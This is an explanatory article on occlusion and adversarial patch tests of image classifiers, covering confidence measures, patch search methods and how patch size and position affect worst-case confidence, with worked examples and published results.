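# Occlusion and patch tests of image classifiers: how patch size and position change worst-case confidence

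## What is measured when part of an image is covered?

In an occlusion test, a tester covers a rectangle of an image and compares the classifier's output for the altered image with its output for the original. A patch test works the same way but allows more kinds of content in the rectangle, such as a grey square, a photograph of leaves, or pixel values chosen to make the classifier fail. Some researchers run these tests to learn which parts of an image a classifier relies on, and others to learn how badly it can go wrong when a branch or a strip of tape hides part of a road sign.

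The effect of a patch of a given size can depend on where it is placed and what it contains. A grey square may barely change the prediction in most positions but ruin it in one, and a square of another colour may do more damage than grey. Anyone measuring this effect first has to decide which positions and contents to allow, and whether to report the typical confidence or the lowest.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

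An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of this research. Most current classifiers are neural networks. The image passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function, and the last layer produces one raw score for every class. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little on its own, so the network converts the whole set with the softmax function:

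p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

Here s_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. The softmax outputs are positive and sum to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the largest output. In an occlusion test, confidence means the softmax probability of the correct class, whether or not the classifier predicts that class.

With only two classes, the formula for confidence reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the logit margin, the correct class's logit minus the other class's. A margin of 2.2 gives a confidence of 0.90, and a margin of zero gives 0.50, the point at which the label flips. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so the effect of a patch depends on the starting margin. A patch that lowers the margin by 2 reduces confidence by about 0.002 if the margin starts at 8, but by 0.46 if it starts at 1, where it also changes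 the label.

If a classifier has K classes, where K is more than two, its label is always right when its confidence in the correct class is above one half and always wrong when that confidence is below 1/K. Between these values, the label is right if every other class has lower confidence. For example, a 1,000-class network can be right with a confidence of 0.20 if every other class is below 0.20.

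### The grey square

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a network trained on ImageNet identifies the object in a picture or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across test images and, for each image, mapped the correct class's probability and the most probable label at each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if a ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the text on the bodywork, but the correct class's probability fell most when the square covered the wheel. The published maps cover only three images, so they illustrate what a network relies on but don't measure it across a dataset.

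*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square across the image in fixed steps, from left to right and top to bottom, and mapping the changes in the network's output as a heat map. Zhou et al. (2014) had already replaced the square's grey fill with random pixel values.

The same sweep can serve as a robustness test if the tester looks at how low the values go as well as where the low ones lie. In *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, Fawzi and Frossard (2016) treated occlusion as a nuisance, a change that leaves the true label intact, like a shift in lighting. They developed a method for estimating robustness to such changes and sampling the troublesome cases. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) credit Fawzi and Frossard with the first patch attack that needs only the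 classifier's outputs. That attack put one-colour rectangles on an image and searched at random over their position and shape. *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion* (2022) describes accuracy after superimposing a rectangle as a "widely adopted" measure of occlusion robustness.

### The patched image

All of these tests fit one formula. Let x be the original image, m a mask of the same size with the value 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside it, and z the fill, the values that go into the rectangle. The patched image is

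x' = (1 − m) · x + m · z

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel survives. Where m is 1 the fill replaces it completely, and no trace of the original remains. A rectangle w pixels wide and h high fits into an image W wide and H high at (W − w + 1) × (H − h + 1) whole-pixel positions, and each position has its own mask.

The notation varies from paper to paper but the content hardly does. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, write the formula with a single colour c in place of z. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, write it with arbitrary content and collect all the images it can produce, for every permitted rectangle, into one set. (They also attach "confidence" to whichever label the classifier predicts.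 On a correct prediction that is the same number as the confidence defined above; on a wrong one it is not.)

*OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) subtracts from each pixel a fraction s of its difference from the fill, which rearranges to the same expression with s as the mask. This version also allows a patch to sit between pixels, because s can lie between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a four-pixel image has values of 0.40 and 0.60 in the top row and 0.55 and 0.72 below. A one-pixel black patch on the top right pixel changes the 0.60 to 0. If the patch moves down half a pixel, it half-covers both pixels on the right, and they become 0.30 and 0.36.

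Papers give patch size either as a side length or as a share of the image, and the two are easy to muddle because area grows with the square of the side. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, which holds 50,176 pixels in all:

| Side of square patch | Pixels covered | Share of image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 px | 100 | 0.20% |
| 25 px | 625 | 1.25% |
| 32 px | 1,024 | 2.04% |
| 50 px | 2,500 | 4.98% |
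| 96 px | 9,216 | 18.37% |

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, give the correct shares for their 50-pixel and 25-pixel patches but describe a 10-pixel patch as covering "barely 2%" of the image. The correct figure is about 0.2%, and a 2% patch would have a side of about 32 pixels. The share of the image covered is a poor guide to how much of the object is hidden. *PatchGuard* (2020), which presents a defence against adversarial patches, includes five pictures, each with a 96-pixel block that covers the whole object but less than a fifth of the image.

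### What may go into the rectangle

The simplest fill is one fixed colour, usually grey. A fixed texture comes next, then a version in which every pixel may move by a bounded amount from its original value, and last arbitrary content, where the tester may write any value into any pixel. Between the first two sits a variant that often appears in the literature, a single colour that the tester may choose freely. The amount of freedom differs enormously. Take a patch of 2 by 2 pixels on a greyscale image with 256 brightness levels:

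| Allowed fill | Different fills available at one position |
|---|---|
| One fixed colour | 1 |
| A fixed texture | 1 |
| Any single colour | 256 |
| Each pixel may change by up to 10 levels | up to 194,481 |
| Arbitrary content | 4,294,967,296 |

Allowing more fills can only lower the worst-case confidence or leave it unchanged, because the fill that produced the lowest confidence is still available. If grey alone brings the confidence down to 0.35 and the tester now allows black as well, the worst case stays at 0.35 unless black brings the confidence lower at some position. The average confidence over fills can also rise, as it does when many harmless colours are added.

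This argument requires one set of fills to contain the other, which the usual ordering of fills does not guarantee. The set of arbitrary fills contains all the others, and the set of single-colour fills includes grey. But a set of leaf textures does not include grey, and a set of bounded changes may not either. For example, a black pixel that can change by at most a tenth of the brightness range cannot become mid-grey. Guo and colleagues call the one-colour fill a special case of their bounded fill, but this is true only when the bound is wide enough for every pixel under the patch to reach that colour.

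Allowing more changes to an image can have a large effect when the larger set of changes contains the smaller one. Guo and colleagues tested a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, on 30 images, looking for any patch position and fill that would change the label. With a 2 by 2 patch, raising the limit on brightness changes from 0.05 to 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1, increased the number of images with such a case from 2 to 6. With a 5 by 5 patch, the number rose from 5 to 22. Their tool proves its answers instead of sampling, so the increases do not come from chance in the search, though up to 7% of its queries for the larger patch ran out of time.

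Yang and colleagues measured how much of an image their patches had to cover to produce a wrong label. Three grey rectangles of free size and position covered 6.67% of the image on average over four ImageNet networks, and three rectangles of freely chosen colour covered 5.37%. Allowing other colours cannot raise the true minimum, because grey is still allowed. But these figures come from a search, and a search with a limited number of tries can do worse when it has more options to look through.

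Only measurement can show which of two fixed fills is worse. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) covered parts of car photographs with foliage, smoke, rubble or plain grey, and tested how well a network that had never trained on covered images could identify the car model from 196 options. Foliage and rubble reduced accuracy more than grey did. The covered regions had irregular outlines, so this is not strictly a patch test, but there is no obvious reason why a rectangle would reverse the result. A texture removes information as grey does, but it also adds edges and patterns that the network may treat as evidence. This effect is much stronger when the fill is optimised against the classifier.

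### The lowest value, the average and the label

Let p(x) denote the classifier's confidence on image x, and p(x') its confidence after a patch covers part of the image. For a given patch size, the worst-case confidence is the lowest p(x') over all allowed positions and fills. The confidence drop for a patch is p(x) − p(x'). Since p(x) doesn't depend on the patch, the patch that gives the lowest confidence also gives the largest drop.

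An invented example shows how far the measures can part. Take an image of 4 by 4 pixels, a classifier with two classes, and a clean confidence of 0.90. A grey patch of 2 by 2 pixels fits in nine positions, three across and three down. Suppose the confidences come out like this, each cell standing for one position of the patch:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
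| **Middle** | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| **Bottom** | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The mean confidence across the nine patch positions is 0.79, a drop of 0.11 from the clean image. A tester who published only the mean would leave readers thinking the patch barely affects the classifier. The minimum is 0.35, a drop of 0.55, and occurs when the patch covers the centre. With two classes, the label changes when confidence falls below 0.50, which happens only at that position.

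The right figure depends on what puts the patch there. If dirt on a lens is equally likely to land at any of the nine positions, the mean describes the ordinary case and the chance of a wrong label is one in nine. Somebody with a sticker who knows the table will choose the centre every time, so only the centre value matters. The distinction also applies to other kinds of perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) starts from the observation that classifiers which fail under worst-case perturbations are fairly robust to random noise.

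Whether the label changes is a separate question, because it depends on the starting confidence. If the centre value had been 0.55, the patch would have removed more than a third of the confidence without changing the label. For an image that starts at 0.52, a drop of 0.03 changes the label. Counting label changes therefore treats a large drop that just fails to change the label as a complete success for the classifier, and a small drop on a doubtful image as a complete failure.

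Over a whole dataset, the label count becomes the attack success rate, which is the share of images the classifier labels correctly when clean but gets wrong once patched. Leaving out images it already gets wrong keeps its ordinary mistakes from being attributed to the patch. But the term covers more than one quantity. Kimhi and colleagues compute a rate for each position, which gives a heat map for the dataset, and they also compute the share of images for which the patch succeeds in at least one position. The invented image above would add a success to one in nine of the heat map's cells and would count in full towards the second figure. Their intermediate measure is the share of images that fail at more than a chosen fraction q of positions. The invented image fails at 11% of them, so it counts at q = 0.10 but not at q = 0.20.

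The reported average confidence drop is calculated by finding the patch position that lowers confidence most in each image, then averaging those drops across images. A reader who took it for the effect of a randomly placed patch would considerably overstate that effect.

Many occlusion studies do not compute a minimum. Gijzen and colleagues measure accuracy at increasing degrees of occlusion and summarise the curve by the area under it. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) likewise reports accuracy and a normalised area under the curve, for five patterns of occlusion on 18 classes of vehicle. These measures are sensible for smoke and vegetation, which are not positioned to cause errors. But the worst case cannot be calculated from them, or from the mean of 0.79. Nine positions at 0.79 each would have given the same mean without any wrong labels.

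## How is the worst position for a patch found?

The surest method is to try every position, moving the patch one pixel at a time and recording the confidence at each. A w × h patch has (W − w + 1) × (H − h + 1) possible positions in a W × H image, so a 50-pixel square in a 224-pixel square image has 175 × 175 = 30,625. Each position requires one forward pass, a single run of the image through the network. If the fill is fixed, such as plain grey, the lowest confidence recorded is the exact worst case for that image and fill over whole-pixel positions. Testing a thousand images takes about 31 million passes.

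The full sweep becomes impractical if the threat model allows a second patch or lets the patch contain anything. A second 50-pixel patch raises the count from 30,625 positions to about 469 million pairs. Free content is worse, because one forward pass is no longer enough to evaluate a position, and the tester also has to search for the most damaging fill. Most location searches are meant to avoid repeating that fill search at every position.

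### Skipping positions

The simplest saving is a search stride. With a stride of S, the tester tries only every S-th pixel in each direction, which divides the number of positions by roughly S². For a 224-pixel image:

| Side of square patch | Stride 1 | Stride 2 | Stride 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 px | 46,225 | 11,664 | 1,849 |
| 25 px | 40,000 | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| 50 px | 30,625 | 7,744 | 1,225 |
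| 70 px | 24,025 | 6,084 | 961 |

With a stride of 5, the true worst position is usually within two pixels of a tested one both horizontally and vertically, though the gap can reach four pixels at the right and bottom edges. This gap matters more for small patches. A 70-pixel square that is off by two pixels in both directions still covers 94% of the intended area, but a 10-pixel square covers only 64%. A stride that works for large patches can therefore miss a small detail that a small patch would have hidden.

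A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of cells, often 16 pixels square, and processes them as a sequence, so a patch's alignment with the grid can affect the result. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) attacked a vision transformer called DeiT-small with optimised 16-pixel patches. The attack success rate was 61.5% when the patch filled one cell exactly and 47.9% when it was placed at random, where it could straddle several cells. A search with a stride of 5 lines up with a 16-pixel grid only at offsets 0, 80 and 160 in each direction, so the patch would exactly fill only 9 of the 196 cells. A stride of 4 or 8 would include them all.

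When there are several patches, a common way to reduce computation is to place them one at a time. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) looks for the most damaging pair from a set of 36 plain masks. Trying every single mask and every pair takes 666 forward passes. The greedy version finds the worst single mask, keeps it in place and then looks for the best partner, which takes 71 passes. It can miss the worst pair, because two masks that each have little effect alone may have a large effect together.

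### A grey square first, optimised content second

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) introduced the shortcut that many later attacks follow. Its rectangular occlusion attack chooses both the position and the content of a rectangle of fixed size. It first chooses the position using a plain grey rectangle, then optimises the content only at that position.

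The search usually uses the classifier's cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the confidence. This loss rises as confidence falls, from 0.11 at a confidence of 0.90 to 1.05 at 0.35, so the position with the highest loss has the lowest confidence. Wu and colleagues slide a rectangle across the image, with a stride of 5 for face photographs and 2 for small pictures of traffic signs, and keep the position with the highest loss. The rectangle has the value 127.5 in each colour channel, the middle of the 0 to 255 range. In the two face examples they print, the rectangles are over the eyes and upper lip.

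Next comes projected gradient descent, which, despite its name, climbs here towards a higher loss. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel value in the rectangle the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Each value z then takes a step of fixed size α in the direction that raises the loss:

z ← clip(z + α · sign(∂L/∂z))

The clipping step, called the "projection", returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. With a step size of α = 8, a value of 127.5 with a positive gradient becomes 135.5, and if the gradient stays positive, it reaches the maximum of 255 after 16 steps. The attacker recomputes the gradient after every step because changing one pixel alters the effect of the others. For faces, Wu and colleagues took 30 steps of size 8 or 50 steps of size 4, and let each value change by at most 127.5, which is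 enough to reach any colour from a mid-grey start.

A gradient step needs a forward pass and then a backward pass, which works back through the network from the loss to the pixels. With a stride of 5, a 70-pixel square fits at 31 × 31 = 961 positions on a 224-pixel image. Optimising for 30 steps at every position takes 961 × 30 = 28,830 gradient steps, while the two-step search takes 961 forward passes and 30 gradient steps. The published pseudocode moves the square's corner across the full width of the image, so it also includes positions where the square would extend past the edge.

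Wu and colleagues also offer a faster version that tries only a shortlist of positions. They compute the gradient once, on the clean image, and for each position add up the squared gradient values of the pixels the rectangle would cover, which needs no further runs of the network. They then try the grey rectangle at the C positions with the largest sums, with C = 30 for faces and 10 for signs, and optimise the patch at the worst of those.

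| Search, 70 px square, stride 5, 30 steps | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise at every position | 28,830 | 28,830 |
| Grey sweep, then optimise once | 991 | 30 |
| Gradient shortlist of 30, then optimise once | 61 | 31 |

The shortlist has two weaknesses. First, a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but a grey rectangle makes large ones, or none where the image is already grey. Second, all 30 candidates may cluster around one spot, because no rule spaces them out and neighbouring positions have similar sums. Two 70-pixel squares one stride apart share 93% of their area. When Wu and colleagues used the attack to train face classifiers, the shortlist gave slightly weaker protection than the full sweep.

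### Moving the patch while its content changes

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, search for position and content together. Their attack starts with random content at a random position. In each round it takes one gradient step on the content, then tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right. It makes the shift that raises the loss most, or leaves the patch in place if no shift raises it. Testing four shifts increases the forward passes per round from one to five. A variant that tests only one random direction needs two.

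One study tested 8-pixel patches on 32-pixel images and kept the patch out of the central 10 by 10 pixels so that it wouldn't hide the object. The patch fits in 625 positions, of which 336 avoid the centre. The study's worst case is the worst of those 336, and a patch that overlaps the centre might do more harm.

This kind of search is greedy, so it stops when no single shift helps, even if a much worse position lies on the other side of the image. Rao and colleagues therefore restart it from new random positions and keep the worst result for each image. The restarts seem to matter more than the moves. On German traffic signs, Rao's team attacked a normally trained network and counted a test image as an error if the network misclassified it with or without the patch. The error rate was 12.5% with the patch fixed near the top left corner, 95.4% with 33 restarts at random places and no movement,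 and 98.8% with movement in four directions.

Letting the patch move helps the attack more when there are few restarts. In a test on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attacked network had been trained on randomly placed adversarial patches. With 3 restarts of 50 rounds each, movement raised the error from 16.8% to 25.7%, though each round took more computation. With the full 33 restarts, all longer than 50 rounds, movement raised the error only from 60.9% to 63.3%.

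A result from Gu and colleagues suggests why the search stops moving the patch. They optimised patches for one position and then shifted them by a single pixel. The shifted patches worked in 0.06% of cases on ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, and 0.27% on DeiT-small. If the content becomes that specific to its position, then after enough gradient steps almost any move lowers the loss, so the patch stays where it is. A joint search would then effectively choose the position in its early rounds, while the content is still crude.

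Both methods need the network's gradients, so an attacker who can only submit images and read the scores has to search by trial. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which choices work best. Their agent, a small neural network, picks the coordinates of each rectangle one after another. Its reward is ln(1 − p) minus a penalty for the area covered, so the reward rises as the confidence p falls and the rectangles shrink. After each batch of attempts, training makes the choices with high rewards more likely. On a ResNet50, the three grey rectangles it found covered 6.57% of the image on average, compared with 18.05% for the earlier random search by Fawzi and Frossard, and both used nearly all of the 10,000 permitted queries. A second version also picks content, from a stock of 30 textures for each ImageNet class, and needed only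 about 1,000 queries. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) applies reinforcement learning to position and content in face recognition, and *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) deals with detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them.

Finding the worst position may not require reinforcement learning. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) randomly changes either the patch's position or its content at each step and keeps the change only if the logit margin falls. It draws new positions from a square around the current one, and the square shrinks during the search. With one 20-pixel patch and 10,000 queries on an ImageNet ResNet, this method succeeded on 79.5% of images. The texture attack of Yang and colleagues succeeded on 49.0%, but it was designed to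 place several patches and was limited to one here.

### Does the grey square point to the right place?

The two-step search assumes, without guarantee, that the worst position for a grey patch is also the worst, or nearly the worst, for optimised content. Suppose a grey patch lowers the confidence to 0.40 on a dog's face and 0.60 on the grass beside it, while optimised content lowers it to 0.05 on the face and 0.01 on the grass. The search picks the face and reports 0.05 instead of 0.01.

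Gu and colleagues give some reason to think such cases occur. They mapped the attack success rate of optimised 16-pixel patches by position and found that on ResNet18 it was highest in the centre of the image. Most ImageNet photographs have their subject in the middle, so Gu and colleagues repeated the test with images whose main object was in a corner. The centre was still clearly the most vulnerable area. They suggest this is because central pixels affect more of the network's neurons. A grey square works by hiding things, so on these images it would probably do most harm in the corner, over the object. The two-step search would then put the optimised patch in the corner, where it is comparatively weak.

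This evidence is indirect because Gu and colleagues did not sweep a grey square over the same images, and a map averaged over many images doesn't give the worst position for any one of them. When the subject is central, as it usually is in ImageNet, the two positions may well be the same. The choice of position may also matter less for some networks. On DeiT-tiny, which is smaller than DeiT-small, the success rate was similar everywhere, even for images with a central object.

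*InfraQR* (2026), an attack on models that interpret infrared images and text together, still uses a grey probe. It tries a grey patch at a set of positions along the image border, then fixes the position before optimising the patch's content. The paper justifies this as fair because a neutral probe favours no particular kind of patch and the rival attacks in the comparison all use the same position. This is reasonable for comparing patch designs, but the position is not necessarily the worst one for any of them.

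Other recent searches use something other than the probe to choose the position. Kimhi and colleagues place the patch where a segmentation network, which labels each pixel by object type, is most confident of an object. *IAP* (2025) weighs how vulnerable a position is against how well the image there would disguise the patch, so the position it selects may not give the lowest confidence.

*InfraPatch* (2026) comes closest to removing the assumption. This attack, also on infrared vision-language models, draws five random positions and runs ten steps of the final patch optimisation at each. Unless one of the five has already succeeded, it continues from the most promising for up to 290 more steps. It therefore ranks positions using partly optimised content, and the whole search takes at most 340 gradient steps. However, five random draws can miss the good positions. If one position in ten is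 good enough, the chance of including one is 41%, and if only one in a hundred is, the chance is 5%. A tester could combine the two ideas by sweeping with grey, keeping 30 well-separated positions and giving each of them ten gradient steps. That would add 300 gradient steps to the sweep, which is still far below 28,830.

### What an incomplete search delivers

A search tries only patches that the threat model allows, so the true minimum confidence can't be higher than the lowest value found. If the search finds 0.12, the true minimum is 0.12 or lower. Similarly, an attack success rate found by searching can underestimate the true rate for its threat model but can't overestimate it. All the methods above can miss the worst patch, except the full sweep with a fixed fill. Even optimising the content at all 24,025 positions of a 70-pixel square could miss it, because gradient steps can stop at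 content that no small change improves, even when very different content would lower the confidence further.

The shortfall can be large. Croce and colleagues ran Rao and colleagues' attack twice on the same ResNet with the same 20-pixel patch. The attack succeeded on 82.2% of images when it used the network's true gradients, but on only 40.6% when it used gradients estimated from 10,000 queries. A tester who had only the second figure would have underestimated the network's vulnerability by about half.

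More steps can change the picture just as much. Rao and colleagues attacked the CIFAR10 network that had trained on randomly placed patches, using three restarts at random positions without movement and varying only the number of gradient steps:

| Gradient steps | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images wrong | 16.4% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 37.9% | 57.2% |

The error hardly changes between 10 and 100 steps, so a tester who stopped at 100 could easily have concluded that the search had found the worst case. The error then triples, and it is still rising at 1,000 steps.

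## How does worst-case confidence change with patch size and position?

With some fills, a larger patch is certain to do at least as much harm as a smaller one, but a patch of a fixed colour, such as a grey square, can do less harm after it grows, even though it covers more of the image.

### Must a larger patch do more harm?

Suppose the threat model allows arbitrary patch content, and the worst 25-pixel patch lowers the confidence on some image to 0.10. An attacker with a 50-pixel patch can place it over the same 25-pixel square, write the same harmful values into that square and copy the original pixels into the rest of the patch. This produces the same image, so the worst 50-pixel patch lowers the confidence to 0.10 or lower.

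The argument requires that the larger patch can be placed to cover the smaller one, wherever the smaller one is, and that the allowed fills include the original pixels. Bounded changes meet the second condition because they can leave a pixel unchanged. A fixed colour or texture usually doesn't, because the larger patch overwrites pixels that the smaller one leaves unchanged.

For example, suppose a classifier with two classes takes an image of two pixels, whose brightness values a and b range from 0 to 1. The logit margin is 3a − 2b. Both pixels start at 1, and covering a pixel sets it to 0.

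| Patch covers | a | b | Logit margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| First pixel | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Second pixel | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Both pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In this two-pixel image, a bright first pixel supports the correct class and a bright second pixel supports its rival. The worst one-pixel patch hides only the first pixel, which gives a confidence of 0.12 in the correct class. The two-pixel patch has only one position and hides both pixels, so the confidence is 0.50. If the attacker could choose the patch's content, they could set the first pixel to 0 and keep the second at 1, which would also give 0.12.

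In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a Pomeranian, the network classified the image as "tennis ball" when a grey square covered the dog's face. A larger square that also hid the ball would remove the evidence for that label, so confidence in the correct breed might fall less.

If a fixed-fill test allows every square up to a given side length, rather than only squares of exactly that length, worst-case confidence cannot rise as that limit increases. In the two-pixel example, the worst case for "up to two pixels" is 0.12. This requires a sweep at every smaller size too.

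### Three sizes at thousands of positions

The PatchMap dataset varies patch size and position together. Kimhi and colleagues released it in August 2025 and described it again in a journal version that December. It holds the outputs of a normally trained ResNet-50 for 2,000 ImageNet images. The patches use two fixed adversarial textures from a public set, "Plate" and "Guitar", each named after the label it is meant to produce. Each texture comes in squares 50, 25 and 10 pixels wide, which move across the image with a stride of 2.

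Kimhi and colleagues chose the stride and the textures in a trial on 50 images, using only 50-pixel patches. They found no difference between strides of 1 and 2, which they attribute to the first layer of ResNet-50, which moves two pixels at a time. The result may not hold for smaller patches, which are more sensitive to the stride. In the same trial, the share of images with at least one position that produced a wrong label was 94% for "Guitar", 84% for "Plate", the second strongest, and 76% for the weakest of the ten textures. PatchMap therefore describes two strong textures, and typical ones would probably do less harm.

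The table shows results at the worst position next to success rates at random positions, which come from a separate experiment on the same type of network. Kimhi and colleagues don't report a random-position success rate for the 10-pixel patches on ResNet-50.

| Texture | Side | Mean confidence drop, worst position | Attack success, worst position | Attack success, random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
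| Plate | 50 px | 0.62 | 84% | 39% |
| Plate | 25 px | 0.60 | 79% | 19% |
| Plate | 10 px | 0.45 | 69% | – |
| Guitar | 50 px | 0.71 | 94% | 32% |
| Guitar | 25 px | 0.62 | 82% | 19% |
| Guitar | 10 px | 0.48 | 71% | – |

At the worst position, patch size has surprisingly little effect on the confidence drop. Halving the side of "Plate" from 50 to 25 pixels removes three quarters of its area but reduces the mean drop by only 0.02. A 10-pixel patch has a twenty-fifth of the area of a 50-pixel one, yet the drop it causes is still 73% as large for "Plate" and 68% as large for "Guitar". The 10-pixel patch covers about 0.2% of the image, and roughly seven images in ten have some position where it changes the label.

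At random positions, shrinking the patch from 50 to 25 pixels halves the success rate of "Plate" and lowers that of "Guitar" from 32% to 19%. Position therefore matters more for the smaller patch. At 50 pixels, "Plate" succeeds about twice as often at the worst position as at a random one, and at 25 pixels about four times as often.

The 2,000 images are enough to detect differences of this size. Even if the network labelled only 1,500 of the clean images correctly, a success rate would typically vary by no more than about two percentage points by chance.

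### Size and the number of harmful positions

Geometry helps explain why the two rates respond so differently. If a classifier depends entirely on one 8-by-8-pixel detail near the middle of a 224-pixel image, a square patch with sides of k pixels (k ≥ 8) hides the whole detail in (k − 7)² positions.

| Side of patch | Possible positions | Positions that hide the detail | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
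| 50 px | 30,625 | 1,849 | 6.0% |
| 25 px | 40,000 | 324 | 0.81% |
| 10 px | 46,225 | 9 | 0.02% |

All three patches can hide the detail, so the worst-case confidence for a grey square would be much the same at every size. But a randomly placed patch is about three hundred times less likely to hide the detail at the smallest size than at the largest. Someone who can choose the position therefore gains little from a larger sticker, while dirt on a lens, which lands at random, becomes much more likely to hide the detail as it spreads.

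The measured rates only partly fit this explanation. A random 50-pixel "Plate" patch succeeds 39% of the time, far more often than the 6% in the example. Photographs may contain so many details the network uses that a patch in most positions covers at least one. Or the patch may change the label without covering anything important, because the network classifies the texture itself as a plate.

Kimhi and colleagues' graded measure, the share of images that fail at more than a fraction q of positions, gives the success rate at both the worst position and a random position. At q = 0, it counts every image with at least one harmful position, so it equals the success rate at the worst position. An image that fails at 30% of positions counts for every q below 0.30, or 30% of the range from 0 to 1. The measure's average over that range is therefore the mean share of harmful positions, which is the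 success rate at a random position.

Two patches can have the same average success rate across positions but very different worst-case rates. A patch that fools the network on half the images at every position, and never on the other half, has a 50% success rate at both random and worst-case positions. A patch that fools the network on every image, but only at half the positions, also has a 50% success rate at random positions, but its rate at the worst-case position is 100%.

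"Plate" and "Guitar" differ in this way, though less sharply. At 50 pixels, "Guitar" is ahead for values of q up to about 0.4, and "Plate" is ahead above that. "Guitar" has a harmful position on more images, so an attacker who can search for that position should prefer it. An attacker who places the sticker at random should prefer "Plate", because its effect depends less on position.

Dividing the random rate by the worst-position rate roughly estimates the share of positions that are harmful on images that have any. This share falls from about 46% at 50 pixels to 24% at 25 pixels for "Plate", and from about 34% to 23% for "Guitar". The estimates are rough because the two rates may not come from the same images. They suggest that shrinking the patch from 50 to 25 pixels mostly removes harmful positions from images that still have some.

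### Is the worst position on the object?

If the most harmful positions lie on the object, an attacker could find them without running the classifier at all. Kimhi and colleagues tried this with a segmentation network called DeepLab-v3+. For each pixel (i, j), the network gives a probability g_b(i, j) that the pixel belongs to the background. The object score of the pixel is

S(i, j) = 1 − g_b(i, j)

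and the score of a patch position is the sum of S over all the pixels the patch would cover. The patch goes wherever this sum is highest. On a row of five pixels with object scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for instance, a patch two pixels wide would cover the third and fourth, whose scores add up to 1.7.

They compared this guided placement with a random position and with a fixed rule that used the best of four preset offsets from the image centre. The classifiers included a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples (images with small changes chosen to cause errors) and CLIP, which labels a picture by matching it with written descriptions and was not trained on the ImageNet labels. The table gives the attack success rates for "Plate".

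| Classifier | 50 px: random | Fixed | Guided | 25 px: random | Fixed | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% | 19% | 15% | 21% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36% | 31% | 39% | 11% | 9% | 14% |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% | 22% | 25% | 29% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% | 35% | 32% | 37% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 38% | 34% | 42% | – | – | – |
| CLIP | 44% | 43% | 47% | 37% | 35% | 43% |

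Guided placement does best in every row, and in the 20 further comparisons with "Guitar" and a third texture, "Typewriter". The gains are smaller than the 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed placement that Kimhi and colleagues report. Across all 31 comparisons, the mean gain is 4.0 points over random placement and 8.5 over the fixed rule. The gain over random placement never exceeds 7 points.

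The 13-point figure fits only the subset that compares 50-pixel "Plate" with the fixed rule, averaged over the four ordinary ImageNet networks. For the same subset, the average gain over random placement is 6 points, not 8. The fixed rule is also a weak baseline, because it does worse than random placement in 30 of the 31 comparisons.

Testing a single patch placed on the object would greatly underestimate the worst case. On ResNet-50, guided placement raises the success rate of the 50-pixel "Plate" patch from 39% to 46%, but the worst position reaches 84%, so guided placement closes only about a sixth of the gap. It closes 2 of 60 percentage points for the 25-pixel "Plate" patch. For "Guitar", it closes 4 of 62 points at 50 pixels and 3 of 63 at 25 pixels.

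Kimhi and colleagues found that the confidence drop at a position correlated strongly with the segmentation network's object score there when the score was above 0.2, especially for smaller patches. In their example maps, most of the positions with the largest drops were on the object, but large parts of the object did not produce large drops.

They attribute this to some parts of an object being more distinctive than others. A dog is much easier to recognise by its head than by its flank, so a patch over the head lowers the confidence more. Their scoring rule misses this difference because it only adds up the probability that each pixel under the patch belongs to any object. A 50×50-pixel patch can score at most 2,500, and every position well inside a large dog scores close to that. The choice between head and flank then depends on tiny differences in the segmentation network's probabilities,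 which are unrelated to how recognisable each part is.

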